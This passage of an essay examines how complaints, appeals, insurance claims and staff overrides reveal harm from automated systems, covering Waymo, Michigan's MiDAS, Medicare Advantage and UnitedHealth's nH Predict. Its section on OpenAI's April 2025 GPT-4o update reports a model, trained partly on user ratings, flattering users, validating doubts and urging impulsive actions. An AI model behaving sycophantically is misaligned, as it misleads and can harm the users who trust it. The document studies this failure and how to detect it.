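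In the first 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. Swiss Re led that study, but at least two of its six authors, Gode and Victor, also worked on Waymo's crash studies. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a later analysis that extended the comparison to 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with drivers of newer cars, which have better safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The age of human drivers' cars therefore explains very little of the difference, though drinking and distraction might explain more.

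Insurance claims are also an imperfect measure of crashes. Two drivers may settle a small dent in cash, which is hard to do with an empty robotaxi, and some people may be more willing to claim against a large company. Both would make Waymo look less safe than it is. Some injury claims arrive long after the crash, which could make it look safer. Claims are still useful because their errors differ from those in police reports. For example, a low rate of reporting to San Francisco's police can't explain a fall in claims.

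### Deaths and the absence of deaths

Deaths are rare enough that even this much driving tells us little about them. Since 2014, US drivers have had about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Suppose a driverless fleet has had no deaths at all. If deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in m miles is

e^(−rm)

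To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below r per mile, the fleet must drive far enough without a death that a rate of r would give only a 5% chance of no deaths. Setting e^(−rm) to 0.05, where m is the number of miles driven, gives m = ln(20)/r, or about 3/r. To show a rate below the human rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet needs about 272 million miles with no deaths, or about 431 million with one.

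*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles, acknowledges that zero or low counts of severe crashes only put bounds on performance. By the formula, a fleet with no deaths in 6.1 million miles could still have a death rate as high as 49 per 100 million miles, about 45 times the human rate.

Waymo has now driven 271.3 million miles, almost exactly the required distance, but it doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it considers the mileage too low for a significant result. It's right to be cautious, because a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would still have a 78% chance of at least one death in 272 million miles, which would fail the test. Even a fleet ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. The national death rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so it isn't a good benchmark for city streets.

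### The same test for a bank's assistant

A bank could try the same method for its assistant, using conversations in place of miles. But it would lack a human benchmark, because police and insurers, who record crashes, don't record how often branch staff misstate a card fee. The bank also couldn't adjust for harder questions, as Waymo adjusts for busier streets, unless it knew how often people got each kind of question wrong.

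A wrong answer also leaves much less evidence than a crash. A crash may leave sensor data, a deployed airbag, a police report and another driver's claim for repairs, so a company that hid it would risk being found out. When the assistant misstates a fee, the customer may be the only person who could notice, and no order like NHTSA's requires the bank to report the error.

One advantage of the assistant is that it can handle a million conversations in a quarter. If every serious harm produced a report and none arrived, the bank could be 95% confident that the rate of serious harm was below about 3 in a million. At the 3% capture rate in the earlier example, that limit rises to 100 in a million. The capture rate for road deaths is presumably close to 100%, so the calculation doesn't need this correction for them.

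## Customer complaints and user ratings

Since a bank usually learns of its assistant's wrong answers only when customers object, it matters a great deal which customers do.

### From a wrong answer to a complaint

If an assistant tells a customer that card payments abroad are free, the customer must notice a 3% charge before they can complain, and must connect it with the assistant's answer rather than with the shop or their own bad memory. They must also know where to complain and think it worth the trouble.

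In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 harmed customers noticed the harm and 30 reported it. That could happen if half of the 300 blamed the assistant, 80% of those knew where to complain, and a quarter of those 120 thought complaining was worthwhile. A link to the complaint form at the end of every chat might raise the 120 to 150, which would add seven or eight complaints, but it wouldn't help the 700 customers who never noticed the charge.

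Some of the 150 who noticed the fee but didn't blame the assistant may still complain about the fee. The bank will probably file those complaints under card charges, where someone searching for complaints about AI won't find them. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, still gets few complaints about firms' use of AI, according to its chief operating officer (Harris, 2026, *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*). This may be because firms are using AI well, or because customers don't know that AI was involved in their problem. The ombudsman is unlikely to be able to help people who take bad financial advice from a general chatbot.

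### Complaints from known victims

A complaint file normally lists only the people who complained, so it doesn't show what share of the victims complained. In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, Raval (2018), who worked at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), avoided this problem for nine consumer protection cases by using the companies' own customer databases, which identified the victims. The complaints came from Consumer Sentinel, which pools complaints made to government agencies and to private bodies such as the Better Business Bureaus (BBBs).

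| Case | Victims | Average loss (approximate) | Complaints per 1,000 victims |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Undisclosed company | 12,311,307 | $40–90 | 0.35 |
| Payday loan applications (Ideal) | 2,010,169 | $30–40 | 0.70 |
| Dietary supplements | 681,124 | $90 | 0.95 |
| Computer security | 304,493 | $60 | 3.5 |
| Payday loan applications (Platinum) | 69,576 | $110 | 7.3 |
| Business opportunity (AdvStrategy) | 11,361 | $2,200 | 28.3 |
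| Business coaching | 6,696 | $1,600–8,000 | 28.8 |
| Money transfers for imposter scams | 2,641 | $500 | 109.4 |
| Business opportunity (MoneyNow) | 1,801 | $2,800 | 143.8 |

The highest complaint rate is about 400 times the lowest. People who lose thousands of dollars complain far more often than people who lose fifty, but the size of the loss leaves much of the variation unexplained. Victims of the two business-opportunity frauds lost similar amounts, yet one group complained five times as often as the other.

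Raval's choice of cases also explains part of the pattern. Each case needed at least 150 complaints so that there would be enough data for the statistical analysis. A fraud with 1,801 victims could therefore get into the study only if it had at least about 83 complaints per 1,000 victims, while the one with 12 million victims needed only about 0.01 per 1,000. A small fraud that few people complained about would be missing from the table.

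These rates leave out complaints that victims made only to the company or their bank. In three national surveys, fraud victims complained to someone other than family and friends in about 45% of instances (Anderson 2021, *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*). But only 5% of victims say they complained to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau (Grosz and Raval 2024, *Amplifying Consumers' Voice*). A bank that reviews the complaints it receives probably sees many more than its regulator does.

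### Which communities complain

Raval also compared the ZIP codes of victims and complainants. After allowing for income, education, age and several other differences, the number of complaints per victim was 61% lower in an area where every resident was Black than in one where none were, and 43% lower for the same comparison with Hispanic residents. According to Grosz and Raval's summary of the published version, people in heavily Black and Latino areas were about half as likely to complain as people in heavily white ones. The data are about neighborhoods, so they can't show which individuals did not complain.

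The gap remained when Raval looked only at cases in which people lost thousands of dollars. Those victims were likely to notice the loss and had good reason to look up the right agency, so not realizing that a company cheated them, or not knowing where to report it, doesn't seem to explain the gap. Distrust of officials doesn't seem to explain it either, because the gap also appeared in complaints to the BBBs, which aren't part of the government. Raval favors a broader lack of social trust as the explanation. In national surveys, 39% of white respondents said that people can generally be trusted, compared with 16% of Black and 17% of Hispanic respondents. That evidence is indirect, and the cause matters less to a bank than the size of the gap.

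Large differences in how often victims complain can reverse a comparison between areas. In 2015, areas with almost entirely Hispanic populations made about half as many fraud complaints per person as areas with no Hispanic residents. When Raval gave more weight to complaints from places where victims rarely complain, the estimated victimization rate was about 10% higher in the Hispanic areas. For Black areas, the complaint rate was 30% to 40% higher before this adjustment, and the estimated victimization rate was about 3.5 times as high after it.

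Complaints could easily mislead a bank that uses them to check whether its assistant treats customers fairly. Suppose the assistant harms 200 of 100,000 customers in one district and 300 of 100,000 in another. If 10% of the harmed customers complain in the first district and 5% in the second, the bank receives 20 complaints from the first and 15 from the second. The second district seems to get better service, although its customers are 50% more likely to be harmed.

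Counting each complaint from the second district twice would fix this, but the bank needs a way to estimate that weight. Raval's weights come from frauds, and there is little reason to expect them to fit conversations about card fees. The bank can still use the same method. Once it discovers that the assistant has been misstating the fee, it can use its logs and payment records to list the customers who got the wrong answer and then paid. Comparing that list with its complaints gives the capture rate in each district. These rates will tend to be too high, because faults that nobody complains about may never be discovered and so would be left out of the calculation.

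Who complains also depends on the channel. In a separate working paper, Raval found that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which handles complaints about US financial companies, hears much more from Black and college-educated areas than the FTC or the BBBs do.

### What complaints have predicted

Despite these gaps, complaints contain information about which companies treat their customers badly. The CFPB first published mortgage complaints in March 2013, releasing 44,857 of them. *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection* (Dou and Roh, 2024) found that banks with more intense mortgage complaints at that date faced more CFPB enforcement actions over the next five years and paid larger settlements.

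This is partly circular, because the CFPB uses complaints to decide where to enforce the law. A bank with many complaints might attract an investigation that an equally bad bank with few complaints would escape. But the banks with more complaints also had lower customer satisfaction scores from the magazine Consumer Reports, which the CFPB doesn't control. Their share prices also fell further when the complaints came out, though investors may have been expecting the enforcement.

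Borrowers seem to have found the complaints informative. Dou and Roh divided each bank's complaints in a county by the number of mortgages it had made there, a reasonable denominator. An increase of one standard deviation in this rate went with 10.5% fewer mortgage applications to the bank after the complaints were published. The drop appeared only in 2014, the year after the database came out. The researchers think this is consistent with banks dealing with the causes of complaints.

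According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *A Note from the Editors* (2024), the Federal Reserve also uses complaints to help decide what to cover in a bank's next examination, and it may start a targeted examination if complaints suggest systemic violations that cause significant harm.

All of this concerns differences between banks. A bank with a new assistant needs to know whether its own product has become worse since last month, which is harder to determine.

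### More complaints without more harm

In October 2020 the FTC made its online fraud form easier to use and cut the process from seven steps to two. Grosz and Raval found that completed online complaints rose by 28% in the following month. The number of visitors to the site did not rise, but more of them finished the form. The redesign also changed the mix of complaints, since the extra ones were more often about telemarketing and imposter scams, where people are less likely to report losing money. It did not close the gap between white and non-white consumers.

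News can have a larger effect. In September 2016 the CFPB fined Wells Fargo $100 million after employees opened accounts in customers' names to meet sales quotas. Customers then became about twice as likely to complain each day, according to a personal data blog's *CFPB enforcement actions spike consumer complaints, but changes aren't permanent*. The misconduct came before the fine, so publicity better explains the timing of the rise. Some of the new complaints may still have been valid, from people who checked their accounts for the first time.

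Generative AI now makes complaints easier to write. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* that about 18% of the text in CFPB complaints was AI-assisted by August 2024. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) reported a lower figure in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, 9.8% of complaints in March 2024, but they counted only complaints that received a score of at least 99% from their detection software. Both studies end in 2024, and the share could well be much higher now.

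Companies also gave some form of relief more often for complaints that Shin and colleagues classed as likely written by AI (49.3%) than for those likely written by people (39.9%). Customers who use AI may differ from those who don't, so the researchers used differences between ZIP codes in internet access and in languages spoken at home to isolate the effect of the writing. They estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9), assuming that those local differences affect relief only through the use of AI. Three online experiments support the result. People acting as complaint handlers were more generous when AI had improved the writing without changing the facts.

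Better writing is a fairly small problem for a bank that counts the complaints it upholds. If 18% of complaints are AI-written and each is 6.9 percentage points more likely to succeed, the overall success rate rises by about 1.2 points. The number of people who complain could change much more, but neither study measures that.

AI can also slow the handling of complaints. In a small sample of the UK ombudsman's cases, up to a third of replies to its initial assessments seemed to be largely AI-written. Harris reports that some submissions cite invented laws or past decisions, which staff then have to check. In the worst cases, paid representatives have answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages. If complaints take longer to confirm, the latest month's count of confirmed complaints will be artificially low.

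Complaint totals have grown quickly. The Federal Reserve received 6,012 complaints in 2023, and Consumer Compliance Outlook's *2024 Aggregate Consumer Complaint Data for Federal Reserve–Supervised Institutions* covers 8,355 that the Fed received, investigated and closed in 2024, though the two counts may be defined differently. Rulebase (2026), a commercial source, reports that CFPB complaints about debt collection rose by 86% in 2025 to 387,400, and that those about crypto rose from 27,000 to 103,000. The totals don't show whether debt collectors behaved worse, had more debts to collect, or dealt with more people who used chatbots to write their complaints.

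### OpenAI's flattering update

Giving a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes far less effort than filing a complaint, so ratings are much more plentiful. But they record whether the user liked the answer, and people can like a bad answer. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

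The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have settled the disagreement, and it decided to release the update based on the users' response.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of signal it had just trained the model to improve. A user who enjoys having a delusion confirmed may also give a thumbs-up, so that a harm is counted as a success.

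OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that users soon complained that the model had become obsequious. One wrote on OpenAI's forum that it called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes even divine. The company acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

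That is a fast response for this field, and the circumstances helped. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at the time at 500 million people a week, so even a tiny share of them could produce many complaints. All of these users had received the change within two days and could remember the earlier model. If the model had become slightly more flattering every month, they would have had no such contrast.

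OpenAI said afterwards that problems with a model's behavior could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned a trial phase for volunteers in some cases. It also said it would revise its use of feedback to favor long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users grow tired of, but not with errors that users don't notice, such as a wrong answer about a pension that a customer accepts for twenty years.

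### Horizon and the complaints nobody believed

Unlike OpenAI, which gave too much weight to pleased users, the UK's Post Office gave too little weight to people who said its computer system was wrong. The system, Horizon, was conventional accounting software with no AI, and it sometimes showed money missing from branches when none was. The Post Office held subpostmasters, who ran the branches, responsible for the shortfalls, and courts convicted hundreds of them of offenses such as theft and false accounting. Many later told a public inquiry that helpline staff had said nobody else was having the problem. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so.

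The subpostmasters met every condition for harm to lead to a complaint. They noticed the shortfalls, many suspected the software, they had a helpline to call, and they risked losing their savings or going to prison. Reporting a large share of the problems did them little good, because the organization receiving the complaints treated each one as a user's mistake.

Suppose a fault affects 100 of 10,000 branches in a year, and 20 helpline advisers each take five of the calls. Each adviser hears about five unexplained shortfalls, which look like five separate cases of carelessness. Someone who read all 100 reports together might notice that the shortfalls followed the same sequence of transactions. But if the advisers close every call as "user error", anyone who later counts the software faults in the database will find none.

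A bank that counts only the complaints it upholds risks the same mistake. If its staff are convinced the assistant is right, they will uphold few complaints, and the low count will seem to prove them correct. The bank needs to record what customers alleged separately from its verdict, and to check each allegation against the conversation log.

### When a change in complaints is informative

Complaints can give early warning of a fault, but some harms take weeks to show up in them. Suppose a faulty update makes a bank's assistant misstate the card fee to 200 customers a day. Each customer sees the charge 30 days later, and 3% complain that day. The bank gets no complaints about the error for a month, and then six extra complaints a day.

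The bank normally gets about 100 complaints a day, and chance alone moves that count by about 10. If the bank watches only this total, the extra complaints would take about 25 days to add up to three standard deviations. If it tracks card fees separately and normally gets one such complaint a day, a jump to seven is obvious immediately. The assistant has misinformed about 6,000 customers by then, but the bank avoids misinforming another 5,000.

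There is a strong case for using complaints this way because a false alarm takes little time to rule out. If a newspaper article about card fees set off the alarm, someone can find that out by reading a few dozen complaints.

Treating the complaint rate as a measure of harm requires more. The bank has to divide by the number of conversations about the same subject, give each month's complaints the same time to arrive, and leave its form, its compensation and its sorting rules alone. It can't do anything about the news or about its customers' chatbots. It can, however, give the new version to a random half of its customers and leave the rest with the old one. Both halves then see the same news and have the same tools. If h is the harm rate and c the capture rate, and both versions handle the same number of conversations, the ratio of true complaints is

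(uses × h_new × c) / (uses × h_old × c) = h_new / h_old

and the unknown capture rate cancels. Suppose each version handles 500,000 conversations, and the bank confirms 30 complaints about the old one and 15 about the new. The best estimate is that harm has halved, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 27% to 93% of the old rate.

This works only if the new version leaves c unchanged. If the new version makes just as many mistakes but sounds more convincing, the share of customers who notice them might fall from 30% to 15%, and the bank would again see complaints drop from 30 to 15. OpenAI's A/B test had a related weakness, since the update may have made users happier with worse answers.

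To check whether c changed, the bank could collect wrong answers from both versions and compare the share of affected customers who complained. At a capture rate of 3%, even with 1,000 affected customers per version, it could detect only a large change in c. It would also need a way to find those wrong answers without relying on complaints.

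## Appeals and reversed decisions

An appeal gives a bank firmer evidence than a complaint because it starts from a recorded decision, such as the assistant's refusal to refund a fee, and someone has to review the case again. The bank knows how many refunds the assistant refused, so it can calculate what share of refusals were appealed. Customers are also unlikely to miss a refusal, whereas 70% of those harmed in the card-fee example never noticed the charge.

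Appeals still depend on who is willing to complain, and like complaints they miss the refunds that the assistant wrongly granted.

### How many refusals were wrong

Suppose a system refuses 10,000 applications in a year, 1,000 of the applicants appeal, and reviewers reverse 800 of the refusals. Assume for now that every reversal marks an error and that every refusal the reviewers upheld was right. Nobody has reviewed the other 9,000 refusals, so the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 8%, if those 9,000 were all right, to 98%, if they were all wrong.

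In general, if people appeal a share a of refusals and reviewers reverse a share r of those, the limits are

ar ≤ share of refusals that were wrong ≤ ar + (1 − a)

The distance between the limits is 1 − a, or 90 percentage points here, whatever the reversal rate. Even a million refusals wouldn't narrow the range if the proportions stayed the same.

It's tempting to use the 80% reversal rate as the error rate, but that works only if people appeal right and wrong refusals equally often. Let e be the true share of wrong refusals, and suppose people are k times as likely to appeal a wrong refusal as a right one. Then

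r / (1 − r) = k × e / (1 − e)

With a reversal rate of 80%, the left side is 4. If k is 4, half of the refusals were wrong, and if k is 36, only 10% were. The factor k can also be below 1, for instance if the system mostly makes mistakes about people who are too ill to appeal. If k is 0.5, 89% of the refusals were wrong.

The reversal rate can fall even if the system hasn't improved. Suppose 1,000 people appeal in one year and 800 win. The organization then explains the right to appeal more clearly, and the next year 2,000 people appeal and 1,200 win. The reversal rate has fallen from 80% to 60% and the number of confirmed errors has risen by half, though the system may not have changed.

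### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan eventually checked the unemployment fraud decisions that nobody had appealed. From October 2013, its unemployment agency used software called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to look for benefit fraud, and until August 2015 it let the software decide many cases without staff involvement. The state charged many of the accused tens of thousands of dollars and took money from their wages and tax refunds, Government Technology reports.

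Only about 7% of the fraud findings from this period were appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that appeals resolved 4,955 cases and 62,784 went unappealed. One reason may be that many people learned of the accusation too late. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that in 2014 the agency had failed to give proper notice, so people could not appeal in time.

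The auditor also found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding affirmed. If that rate held for all 4,955 cases, the appeals alone would put the share of wrong findings somewhere between 7% and 99%. The agency then reviewed the unappealed cases:

| How the agency made the finding | Unappealed cases | Share reversed on review |
|---|---:|---:|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
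| All | 62,784 | 70% |

Combining the review with the appeals gives an overall error rate of about 72%. The review made it possible to replace a wide range with one number because it covered people whether or not they had appealed. Using the 92% reversal rate on appeal as the error rate would have overstated it by about 20 percentage points. On these figures, people with a wrong finding were about four and a half times as likely to appeal as people with a correct one, but only 9% of those with a wrong finding appealed.

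A partial review also overstated the share of wrong decisions. In December 2016, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in its headline that 93% of the state's fraud findings were wrong. That figure came from 22,427 of about 53,600 cases (Associated Press (2017)), and the software had decided all 22,427 alone. When the agency finished reviewing the software-only cases, the figure was 85%, and it was much lower for cases that an investigator had also handled.

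The agency completed the review in August 2017, when the findings were two to almost four years old. It was refunding $20.8 million, and the state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people the month before, according to WKAR (2017).

### Reversals that change nothing

Partway through its review of the cases that staff had handled, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency traced 72% of the reversed findings to its averaging of quarterly wages (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). For example, someone might earn $1,300 a week for six weeks, lose the job and claim benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. The employer reports $7,800 for the quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, that is $600 a week, so the person seems to have been working throughout the claim.

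A single successful appeal could have exposed this fault if someone had asked why the finding was wrong and how many other findings used the same calculation. But an appeal normally settles only one person's case. The judge cancels the penalty, the agency refunds the money, and the software repeats the calculation for the next claimant. Reversals can accumulate for years without anyone correcting the system.

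The reversal rate should have been a warning. Judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions of all kinds in the year to September 2016, so the 92% rate for fraud was far above normal, even though the periods differ. Government Technology reports that, according to the agency's records, officials should have known about a problem with the system's data more than a year before they stopped the automatic findings.

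Someone has to read the cases together to see the pattern, as with the complaints about Horizon. Ten reversals that all involve averaged wages are reason enough to check every finding based on averaged wages.

### Reversals that aren't errors

The Michigan review also shows that a reversed decision can be partly correct. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. A test of whether MiDAS could detect overpayments would count many of these cases as successes. The agency was also reviewing its own work under pressure from a member of Congress, which may have made it more willing to reverse doubtful cases.

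Other reversals depend on facts that the first decision-maker didn't have. The Michigan agency says that appeal hearings often bring out new facts. In the bank example, the assistant might refuse a refund because the customer offers no evidence of the wrong answer. The customer then appeals with a screenshot of the chat, and the bank pays. The refusal was reasonable given the information in the claim, so a reviewer could fairly record no error by the assistant. But the bank already had the chat in its logs, and the customer had to appeal to get money the bank owed. Whether this counts as an error depends on whether the bank is judging the assistant's reasoning or the whole process.

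A bank may also grant a €30 refund it had refused, either to keep a good customer or because arguing would cost more. In those cases the reviewer hasn't decided that the refusal was wrong. Where the rules leave room for judgment, two careful reviewers may disagree without either making a mistake.

Of the 800 reversals in the earlier example, suppose 300 rest on new documents and 100 are goodwill payments. Then only 400 of the reversed refusals were wrong on the information available at the time, and the range for the error rate moves from 8–98% to 4–94%. Some upheld refusals may also be wrong, especially if reviewers trust the software as the Post Office's helpline staff trusted Horizon. If reviewers wrongly upheld 50 of the 200, both limits rise by half a point. These corrections roughly halve the number of confirmed errors but leave the range about as wide, since most of the uncertainty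 comes from the 9,000 people who never appealed.

### Medicare Advantage denials

The largest published appeal figures for decisions of this kind come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the coverage that older Americans would otherwise get from the government. Many services need the insurer's approval in advance. Some insurers use AI to review these requests, but the data don't separate decisions made with AI from the rest.

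Insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials. The earlier formula puts the share of wrong denials between 9% and 98%, or roughly 380,000 to 4 million denials. KFF cautions that a reversal may mean only that the original request lacked required documents.

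The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and the success rate of appeals stayed above 80% every year. If the earlier appeals had been the strongest cases, the additional ones should have been weaker and the success rate should have dropped. The continued high rate suggests that many other denials would be overturned if more people appealed. This evidence is indirect, because membership grew by half over the period and the mix of services may have changed.

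Comparisons between insurers depend heavily on the denominator. Multiplying KFF's figures for requests per member by the share denied gives the number of denials per member:

| Insurer | Requests per member | Share denied | Denials per 1,000 members (approximate) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 130 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 130 |
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 130 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 360 |

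UnitedHealth denied three times the share of requests that Elevance did, but about the same number per member. An insurer that requires approval for many routine services will have a lower denial rate, because it approves most of those requests.

Reversal rates also vary, from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. Kaiser's lower rate isn't good evidence that its denials are more accurate. Kaiser may make better decisions, but it also runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may settle more disagreements before a formal denial. Its members appealed only 1.6% of denials, so on these figures alone, anywhere from 1% to 99% of its denials could be wrong.

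Reversal rates also vary by type of service. In the government's own Medicare program, 28.7% of first appeals succeeded in 2022, but the rate was 63.9% for medical equipment and similar supplies and 26.3% for non-emergency ambulance trips. People appealed 1.5% of equipment denials and 19.6% of ambulance denials. Two insurers with equally accurate reviewers could therefore have very different reversal rates if one handled more equipment requests. Medicare Advantage insurers don't have to report their figures by service, although the government is running a pilot this year and expects to extend the requirement to all plans in 2027.

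### The 90% figure for nH Predict

The widely shared claim that an AI tool at UnitedHealth has a 90% error rate comes from a lawsuit. The tool, nH Predict, is from the company's subsidiary naviHealth and estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. Patients and their families sued in November 2023. They allege in the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to cut off payment for nursing care, knowing that it was wrong 90% of the time.

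The plaintiffs base the 90% on their belief that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but that number comes from a study of plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. In Medicare Advantage, the share was more than 50 times as high in 2024. Even if both of the plaintiffs' figures applied to nH Predict, the share of wrong denials could be anything from 0.2% to 99.98%. KFF's 80.7% can't replace these figures, because it covers requests for every kind of service and isn't specific to nH Predict.

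Two of the patients' cases show what the appeal figures leave out. Jackie Martin did not appeal, so his denial would be one that nobody re-examined. Gene Lokken's family did appeal, but the insurer did not cover the care he received after the denial. A calculation like the one above would count his case as a correct denial, although his family disputes that it was correct. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) acknowledges these facts about the appeals but denies the alleged error rate, and suggests that the plaintiffs' reversal figure describes the whole market.

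The company's main defense is that nH Predict doesn't deny coverage. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the nurses and therapists who coordinate care may approve it but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria without relying on the tool. The coordinators use nH Predict to plan a patient's discharge and to help choose dates for checking whether the patient still needs care. Even if this is accurate, the tool could affect the number of denials, because an earlier check gives a physician an earlier chance to end coverage. The plaintiffs also allege that the company disciplined staff who departed from the tool's estimates.

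A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). The company brought in naviHealth's staff and software at the same time, so the increase can't be traced to one or the other. It also doesn't measure how many of the additional denials were wrong.

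In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It let the plaintiffs continue with claims that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. As of September 2026 the judge had not certified a class, so the case did not yet formally cover other patients. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial, but Georgetown Law lists several later scheduling orders, so that date may have moved.

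A trial may never produce an error rate, because the contract claims depend on who made the decisions and the March 2026 order lets UnitedHealth withhold the tool's data and source code. UnitedHealth must still hand over documents about how the tool works and how the company used it. The appeal records can't settle who made the decisions. They show whether a denial was upheld, but not whether the physician who signed it would have decided differently without the software's estimate.

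## Staff overrides and corrections

An employee who deletes an incorrect card fee from the assistant's draft leaves a record before the customer has any reason to complain or appeal. The employee also knows the subject, is paid to check, and may see every draft rather than only the ones that upset someone. But, as with the physicians in the nH Predict case, an approval doesn't show how much thought the employee gave the draft, or whether they read it at all.

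### How bank supervisors read overrides

In its 2011 guidance, the OCC treated overrides as a sign that a model has limitations or isn't working quite as intended. It expected banks to find out why staff overrode a model and to track how the overrides performed. It thought a model often needed revising or rebuilding if staff overrode it at a high rate, or if their overrides consistently improved its performance.

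A bank can calculate its override rate by counting overrides, but it has to wait for results to learn whether they improve performance. Some regulators have built rules around the rate. The CBUAE, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, requires institutions to limit the frequency and size of overrides, and to recalibrate or replace a model that staff override frequently and materially. Such a limit could easily backfire, because an employee close to it has a reason to leave a bad output alone, which would lower the rate without improving the model. The Central Bank of Bahrain requires banks to identify overrides of their credit ratings and track the performance of those overrides separately.

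Tracking a loan can show whether an officer was right to approve an applicant the model would have refused, but when the officer refuses an applicant, there is no loan to track.

The 2026 replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, doesn't mention overrides. It says only that user feedback can help with a model's later development.

### One model, two teams

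Suppose staff review 1,000 of the assistant's drafts, 100 of which are wrong. A careful team catches 60% of the errors but also wrongly changes 5% of the 900 good drafts. A hurried team catches 20% of the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the good drafts.

| | Errors corrected | Good drafts changed | Total overrides | Errors sent to customers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Careful team | 60 | 45 | 105 | 40 |
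| Hurried team | 20 | 9 | 29 | 80 |

The model is the same in both rows, but the careful team overrides 10.5% of drafts and the hurried team overrides 2.9%. A manager who took a high rate as a sign of a bad model would worry about the careful team, when the hurried team is the one to worry about. Checking whether each override was correct wouldn't help much either, because 69% of the hurried team's overrides are right, compared with 57% of the careful team's. That check would miss the difference between the teams, which is in the drafts they left unchanged.

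If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of wrong outputs that staff change, and f the share of good outputs that they change, the override rate is

o = ed + (1 − e)f

and the error rate is

e = (o − f) / (d − f)

For the careful team this gives (10.5 − 5)/(60 − 5), or 10%, which is the correct error rate. A bank can therefore calculate the error rate from overrides, but only if it knows how attentive its staff are. It could measure d by planting known errors among the drafts, or get both figures from random quality checks. Without these figures, the bank can't be sure even whether the model has improved or worsened. If the model's error rate doubled and the careful team became as hurried as the other team, overrides would fall from 105 to 48.

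*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two opposite ways people misuse such tools. In automation bias, people follow a recommendation despite having information that would show it is wrong. In algorithm aversion, they ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. In the formula, automation bias lowers d and algorithm aversion raises f. Earlier research suggests that time pressure and complicated tasks make automation bias worse.

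### Doctors and medication alerts

Hospitals have collected override data for decades. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the ordering system may warn about an allergy, an interaction with another drug, or a dose too high for a patient with weak kidneys, and the doctor can dismiss the warning. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of these warnings and found average override rates that ranged from 46% to 96%.

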